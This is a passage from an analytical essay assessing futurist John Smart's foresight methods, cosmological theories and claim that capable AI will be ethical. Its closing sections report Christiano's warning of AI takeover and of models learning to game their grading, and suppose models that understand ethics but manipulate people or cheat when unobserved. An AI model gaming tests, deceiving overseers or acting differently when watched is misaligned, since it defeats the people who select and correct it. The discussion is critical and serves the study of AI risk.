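Smart's favourite evidence comes from the psychologist Gabriele Oettingen of New York University. As he described her trials to Fisher, some people imagined success and then made a plan, others imagined failure first, and others imagined success and then the obstacles. She measured how much they got done, how well they had predicted it and how long they persisted when something unexpected went wrong, though he conceded that the measure of persistence was "squishy". The best order was to imagine success, then obstacles, and then make a plan with at least one "if this happens, I will do that" statement. By his account, this made people's predictions 30 to 120 percent more accurate and raised their output by 50 to 150 percent.

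At least one trial supports the lower part of his range for output. In *Self-regulation Strategies Improve Self-discipline in Adolescents*, Duckworth, Grant, Loew and colleagues (2011) randomly assigned 66 American high-school students preparing for an important exam to a 30-minute written version of Oettingen's exercise or to an unrelated writing task. Students who did the exercise later completed over 60 percent more practice questions than the other group. The sample was small, and the trial was not an independent check because Oettingen was one of the researchers. It also measured how much work students did, which can increase without any improvement in their ability to judge what will happen in the world.

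The strongest evidence on forecasting itself comes from tournaments that the US intelligence community sponsored in the early 2010s. Chang, Chen, Mellers and colleagues (2016) reported four years of results in *Developing Expert Political Judgment*. The organisers randomly assigned volunteers to receive training or not, then asked them for the probability of world events. They marked the answers with the Brier score, which in its simplest form is the square of the gap between the forecast and the outcome, so lower is better. An 80 percent forecast scores 0.04 if the event happens and 0.64 if it does not.

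The training took less than an hour. It taught people to start from how often similar events had happened, to average different estimates and to watch for common biases. In each of the four years, the trained forecasters scored 6 to 11 percent better than the untrained group, a modest gain but a worthwhile one for such short training.

This result is encouraging for part of what Smart teaches. The skill he calls anticipation covers similar ground, and his advice to study the past before looking ahead resembles the tournament lesson about similar events. But most of the tournament questions had answers within about a year, so the result gives little evidence about forecasts for 2050. It also gives no evidence about the other skills he teaches, such as recruiting allies or keeping a team together, which have no equivalent of the Brier score.

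When Fisher asked Smart how he wins organisations over to foresight, Smart cited other people's research on separate parts of his method, not a trial of his own courses. A teaching award like the one from the Command College shows that a course was well regarded, but not that the officers made better decisions afterwards. An organisation like the Navy could test the course directly and fairly easily by assigning officers at random to take it now or a year later, having both groups make forecasts in the meantime, and comparing their scores. Smart seems to accept that his field needs work of this kind, since *The Foresight Guide* lists "grounding and validating our scholarship" among the profession's main challenges.

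## What does he say about intelligent machines, and does the argument hold?

Smart thinks intelligent machines are a natural stage in the growth of life and will probably be more ethical than people. His argument has four steps. Complex systems change partly at random and partly along a predictable course. The most advanced ones keep doing more with fewer resources. Machine intelligence is therefore the next stage, here and on other planets like Earth. Finally, the networks that survive grow more ethical as they grow more capable. His optimism about AI depends on this last step, which has the least evidence.

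### Evolution, development and compression

The argument starts from *evo-devo*, short for evolutionary developmental biology, which studies how the growth of embryos and the evolution of species affect each other. According to Chou, Smart's key example in his May 2003 Stanford talk was the thumbprints of identical twins. The twins grow the same organs and pass through the same stages of life, but their thumbprints differ. Smart calls the predictable part of such change *development* and the unpredictable part *evolution*. He thinks both are at work in societies, technology and the universe.

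In *Humanity Rising*, Smart (2015) argued that if the universe grows, reproduces and dies, as some scientists suspect, it must have predictable stages. Biologists can predict how an embryo will grow because they have watched many embryos, but nobody has observed a second universe, or a second planet that produced a technological civilisation. The Acceleration Studies Foundation cites convergent evolution as evidence. Unrelated species often arrive at similar solutions, such as the camera-like eyes that octopuses and people evolved separately. This is good evidence that some outcomes recur on Earth, but weak evidence that the universe develops in predictable stages.

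Smart has acknowledged the gap between his theory and evo-devo biology. In *Evo Devo Universe?* (2009), he wrote "evo devo" without a hyphen to separate his "speculative philosophy and systems theory" from the "legitimate science" of evo-devo biology. He has since used the hyphen in the name of his Evo-Devo Institute, which makes the distinction easier to miss.

Smart uses *STEM compression* for the tendency of complex systems to do more with less space, time, energy and matter. In 2003 he called it MEST compression. Computer chips are the clearest case, since engineers have fitted more and more transistors into the same area while each operation has needed less time and energy. For the rest of the universe's history, Smart relies on Chaisson's measure of energy flow per gram, which gives some odd results. In Chou's notes, jet engines score several hundred times higher than human brains.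 The measure also tracks the density of energy use rather than its efficiency, so a system can score high while wasting most of its energy.

In his essay for Elon University, Smart (2026) places AI at the end of a series of networks: self-copying chemicals, complex cells, many-celled bodies, nervous systems, and human culture and technology. Each new network was faster and more adaptable than the last by orders of magnitude, and the older ones survived beneath it. He therefore rejects the idea of AI as an alien intelligence and calls it "a new, natural, network layer of life". Even if he is right, it does not follow that AI is safe, since viruses are natural too.

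Smart again uses embryos to support his claim about ethics. Developing systems become more stable as they mature. According to Evo Devo Universe, a research group he co-founded, the miscarriage rate in human pregnancy falls from 40 percent in the first week to 0.1 percent in week 42. In *The Goodness of the Universe*, a 2021 essay for the space website Centauri Dreams, Smart argued that civilisations also become more stable, held together by a growing but largely hidden "network ethics and empathy". He cited the psychologist Steven Pinker and the historian Rutger Bregman, who argue that people have become more restrained over history.

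A reader named Alex replied that embryos with serious defects die early, so the survivors are bound to look stable. Smart answered that this and the organism's growing complexity both play a part, though his "intuition" was that complexity mattered more. But stability doesn't imply goodness, since an adult tiger is more stable than a tiger embryo but no kinder.

### Inner space

Smart argues that if intelligence keeps packing more computing into less space, it should eventually reach a physical limit in conditions like those of a black hole. He calls this the *developmental singularity*. His 2009 chapter in NASA's *Cosmos and Culture* presents it as the narrowest of three nested hypotheses. The widest is that the universe is an information processor, and the middle one adds that it both evolves and develops. Smart warned that each narrower hypothesis was more speculative than the one before.

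Black holes also appeal to him because the physicist Lee Smolin has proposed that universes reproduce through them, with each new universe inheriting its parent's physical constants with slight changes. The universe would then have parents and offspring, as Smart's comparison with embryos requires, and intelligence might play a part in its reproduction. Nobody has observed another universe, so this idea has no support from observation.

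The *transcension hypothesis* applies the same reasoning to other civilisations, proposing that advanced ones turn to inner, miniaturised worlds instead of spreading through space. It grew out of Smart's 2002 article on the Fermi paradox, the puzzle that we see no other life in a galaxy that seems to have had ample time to fill with it. Smart first presented the idea at an academic meeting in 2010, at a Royal Society conference on extraterrestrial life. A single civilisation that kept expanding could undermine this explanation of the paradox, because it might be visible across the galaxy. Smart answers that the inward turn is a developmental stage that every surviving civilisation goes through, but this assumes what he needs to show.

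Smart and the philosopher Clément Vidal founded Evo Devo Universe in 2008 to study ideas of this kind. It held its first conference in Paris that October, with money from the city's Complex Systems Institute. According to Evo Devo Universe, about 120 scholars now belong to its private discussion list. Every member must have published a substantial article, which can be a good web article, and at least half must have an institutional post. The group meets alongside the annual Conference on Complex Systems, and the academic publisher Springer published a collection of its members' research in 2019. A nonprofit called the Evo-Devo Institute sponsors the group.

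Evo Devo Universe concedes on its website that the milestones people use to chart acceleration "can be arbitrary". It also lists prominent scientists whose work it considers compatible with its own, but notes that most of them are not members and may not agree. The group offers a prize for research on whether advanced life creates some of the double stars that astronomers observe, which might produce evidence for or against its ideas.

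### Views on AI risk, 2003 to 2026

In his boldest statement about AI, also one of his earliest, Smart claimed that AIs "will be, must be, far more ethical than us" because they will be able to learn so much more than people. The website Improve the News dates the quotation to 1 January 2003, probably meaning just the year, and gives no source. It may come from "Considering the Singularity", an essay Smart published in a collection that year, but this is unconfirmed.

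He certainly held this view at the time. In the Stanford talk, as Chou recorded, he predicted that "highly ethically constrained" machines would help move human minds into computers around 2060. He expected safety to become a central concern around 2050, but he thought the machines would by then be quick to correct their own mistakes.

By 2021 he was hedging more. *The Goodness of the Universe* was partly about Alexander Zaitsev, a Russian astronomer who had been sending radio messages to nearby stars since 1999 without asking permission. Zaitsev believed that any civilisation able to receive them would be kinder than ours. Smart broadly agreed, and expected life beyond biology to be more ethical than biological life could be. But he admitted that "there is little science today to prove or disprove such beliefs". He also thought David Brin had the most helpful position, that scientists should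 hold an international debate before anybody sent more messages, so in practice he did not want to rely heavily on advanced minds being kind.

In an interview with Danaylov (2022), *Danko Nikolic and John Smart on AI, Practopoiesis, and Autopoiesis*, he also discussed alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to pursue the goals people intend, and *biomimicry*, which here means making AI safe by copying nature. The Trajectory, a podcast about what should come after humanity, released another interview with him on 30 January 2026. According to the show notes, Smart described human-level AI as a "meta-system transition" as important as the first cells or brains.

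The Elon essay is his most detailed recent statement. The university dates it to January 2026, but Smart must have revised it later, because he cites an OpenAI announcement of 5 February that a programming model had helped to debug its own training. He concluded from this that AI had begun *recursive self-improvement*, Vinge's cycle of machines building better machines. Less than a year earlier, in the title of another essay for the same centre, he had placed "truly self-improving AI" beyond 2035. He may have been using two standards, since helping to debug a training run is much less than carrying out the whole cycle without people.

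He now compares AI development to the domestication of animals. People keep the systems that work well with them and retire the rest, while AIs increasingly check other AIs for bias, deception and security flaws. Smart expects a balance between large "top-down" AIs run by companies and governments and millions of personal AIs controlled by individuals. He expects the personal AIs to push back if a government's AI overreaches, and the large systems to help detect and stop any personal AI that turns malicious.

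This rests on his *95/5 Rule*, which was already a listed subject of his 2015 paper. Smart writes that in any healthy complex system, about 95 percent of what we see is unpredictable and under local control, while only 5 percent is predictable and under central control. He does not explain in the essay how to calculate these percentages, such as whether to count a country's laws by their number, their cost or their effect on people's lives. The word "healthy" also makes the rule hard to disprove, because its defenders can call any exception unhealthy.

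Smart supports his forecast of a balance with figures he attributes to the research group Epoch AI. He says computing for small, local AI is growing twentyfold a year, compared with fivefold for large central systems, and that local AI should be more capable by 2031. But a large amount of computing power spread over many small machines does not make any one of them as capable as the biggest model. He also expects personal AIs to act politically for their owners, citing research which found that no government has withstood a nonviolent movement of 3.5 percent of its people. But the people in those movements turned out in person, often at some risk, and officials may find it easier to ignore large numbers of messages from software.

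Some of his advice does not depend on these theories. For important decisions, Smart recommends consulting trusted people and at least two competing AIs, and pausing if the AIs disagree. This should catch some errors, but not those the AIs share because they learned from similar data.

Smart's conclusion has barely changed since 2003, but his reasons have. He used to think a machine would be good because it could learn so much, and now thinks machines will be good because people select them and other machines monitor them. The newer argument is more plausible and gives people a role in the outcome. But it supports a weaker claim than that machines "must be" good, since nobody would need to retire bad machines if greater learning ability had already made them good.

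### Testing the 2003 forecasts

The dated schedule in Chou's notes of the Stanford talk lets readers check how well Smart predicted the arrival of AI. Smart called the schedule a "caricature", so small errors in the dates matter little.

| Forecast in 2003 | Smart's date | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| People widely use computers through ordinary language | 2020–2040 | Happened early in the period |
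| Machines have significant but limited autonomy | 2040–2050 | Happened at least 14 years early, on a reasonable reading |
| Safety and oversight are a central concern | About 2050 | Already a major public issue |
| AI claims self-awareness, and the full copying of human minds into computers begins | About 2060 | Chatbots can produce the claim, but nobody has copied a mind |

Smart's forecast about language was very good. He expected "linguistic" interfaces to replace the windows and icons of 2003, and conversational AI came into mass use around 2023. He was much too cautious about autonomy. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure*, METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI systems, measured autonomy by *time horizon*, which is how long a skilled human would need for tasks that a model completes half the time. The horizon was about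 an hour in March 2025. By November 2026 public models reached up to 27 hours on new and harder tasks, and the horizon was doubling about every 3.6 months.

At that rate, in less than two more years models would be able to complete tasks that take a person a working year, or about 2,000 hours. The trend may not last that long, and METR's tasks mostly involve software. They do not test whether a machine can repair and supply itself, which Smart expected from around 2050. Even so, 2060 would be a good estimate only if the singularity required abilities far beyond those METR measures.

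The date came from a pattern in history more than from any study of machines. Smart divided the years since 1390 into technological periods, each ten years shorter than the one before, from 110 years for the first to 10 years for 2040–2050. The next period would have no length, so the series has to reach a climax around 2050, whatever engineers are doing. A measurable trend is a better basis for a forecast, and Smart gave an example in the same talk. In 1977 the chemist Richard Dickerson found a formula for the number of proteins whose structure scientists had solved. It predicted 12,066 for March 2001, and the actual number was 12,123.

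The error in timing also affects his argument about ethics. In 2003 he expected about 30 years between the start of the "symbiotic" age in 2020 and the arrival of strongly autonomous machines, which would have given people and machines a generation to adapt to each other. If autonomy arrives much sooner, there is less time for the selection he now relies on.

Uploading, or the copying of minds, has made the least progress of anything on the schedule, but it helps explain another of Smart's projects. In 2010 he co-founded the Brain Preservation Foundation, where he is vice president. According to the Acceleration Studies Foundation, the project was inspired by a 1988 article in which Charles Olson argued that chemicals could cheaply preserve a person's brain at death, along with the memories and identity it holds. The Brain Preservation Foundation wants to develop this technology and make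 it available to everybody. For people who expect uploading later this century, preservation would be a way to wait for it. Nobody yet knows whether a preserved brain keeps everything that makes up a mind, or whether anybody will ever be able to read it.

### Would more capable machines be kinder?

The main reason to doubt Smart's argument comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2012), who argued in *The Superintelligent Will* that more or less any level of intelligence could in principle go with more or less any final goal. He called this the *orthogonality thesis*. By intelligence he means skill at finding ways to achieve a goal, and that skill does not determine what the goal should be. If Bostrom is right, Smart's "must be" is wrong, because a machine could understand human ethics very well and use the knowledge only to manipulate people, as a good con artist does.

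More learning might not help. Yudkowsky argues that minds able to modify themselves precisely will tend to keep the goals they started with. A machine built to maximise profit, for example, would judge any change to its goals by the effect on profit, so it would reject one that made it generous. This reasoning fits machines with clear, stable goals, but it may not fit present AI systems, whose goals, if they have any, come from training and may be muddled.

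Smart does not mention Bostrom in the Elon essay, but his talk of domestication suggests a reply to Bostrom's thesis, which is about which minds are possible. Smart is now asking which ones will last. He says that unreliable or rogue AIs are "useless to the new network that is emerging", so they will not last. Harmful superintelligence could then be possible but rare, much as people can breed vicious dogs but most breeders do not.

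This reply is reasonable, but selection works only on what the selector can see. A breeder soon finds out whether a dog bites, and the dog does not know it is being tested. Paul Christiano, a pioneer of training AI on human feedback, fears that AI training is different. Forbes Australia (2026) reported in *'Sock puppets'* that he warned in Toronto in November 2026 of "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next three years". He worries that training rewards models for high scores instead of for helping people, and that the models are learning to game the grading. If so, people may be selecting for skill at passing tests. AI auditors help only if they are not gaming their own tests.

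Present systems cannot settle the matter, because companies train their models to be both capable and well behaved. If a newer model behaves better than an older one, the extra safety training may be the reason. Good answers to ethical questions are also weak evidence, since a model can give the right answer and not act on it. A fairer test would increase a model's ability, keep its ethical training the same, and observe how it behaves when it has no sign that anyone is checking. If models cheated more skilfully as they became more capable, that would count against Smart. He could still reply that they were not yet capable enough, but he would then need to specify the level of ability his argument requires.

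Smart writes that life's networks are immortal but that individuals and species are not. Even if he is right about networks, one made of machines and living things could flourish, and grow more ethical by its own standards, without human beings in it. He is reassured that older layers of life survive when new ones appear, as bacteria did when animals arrived. But humanity is a single species, not a vast and varied group like bacteria, and most species that have ever lived are extinct.
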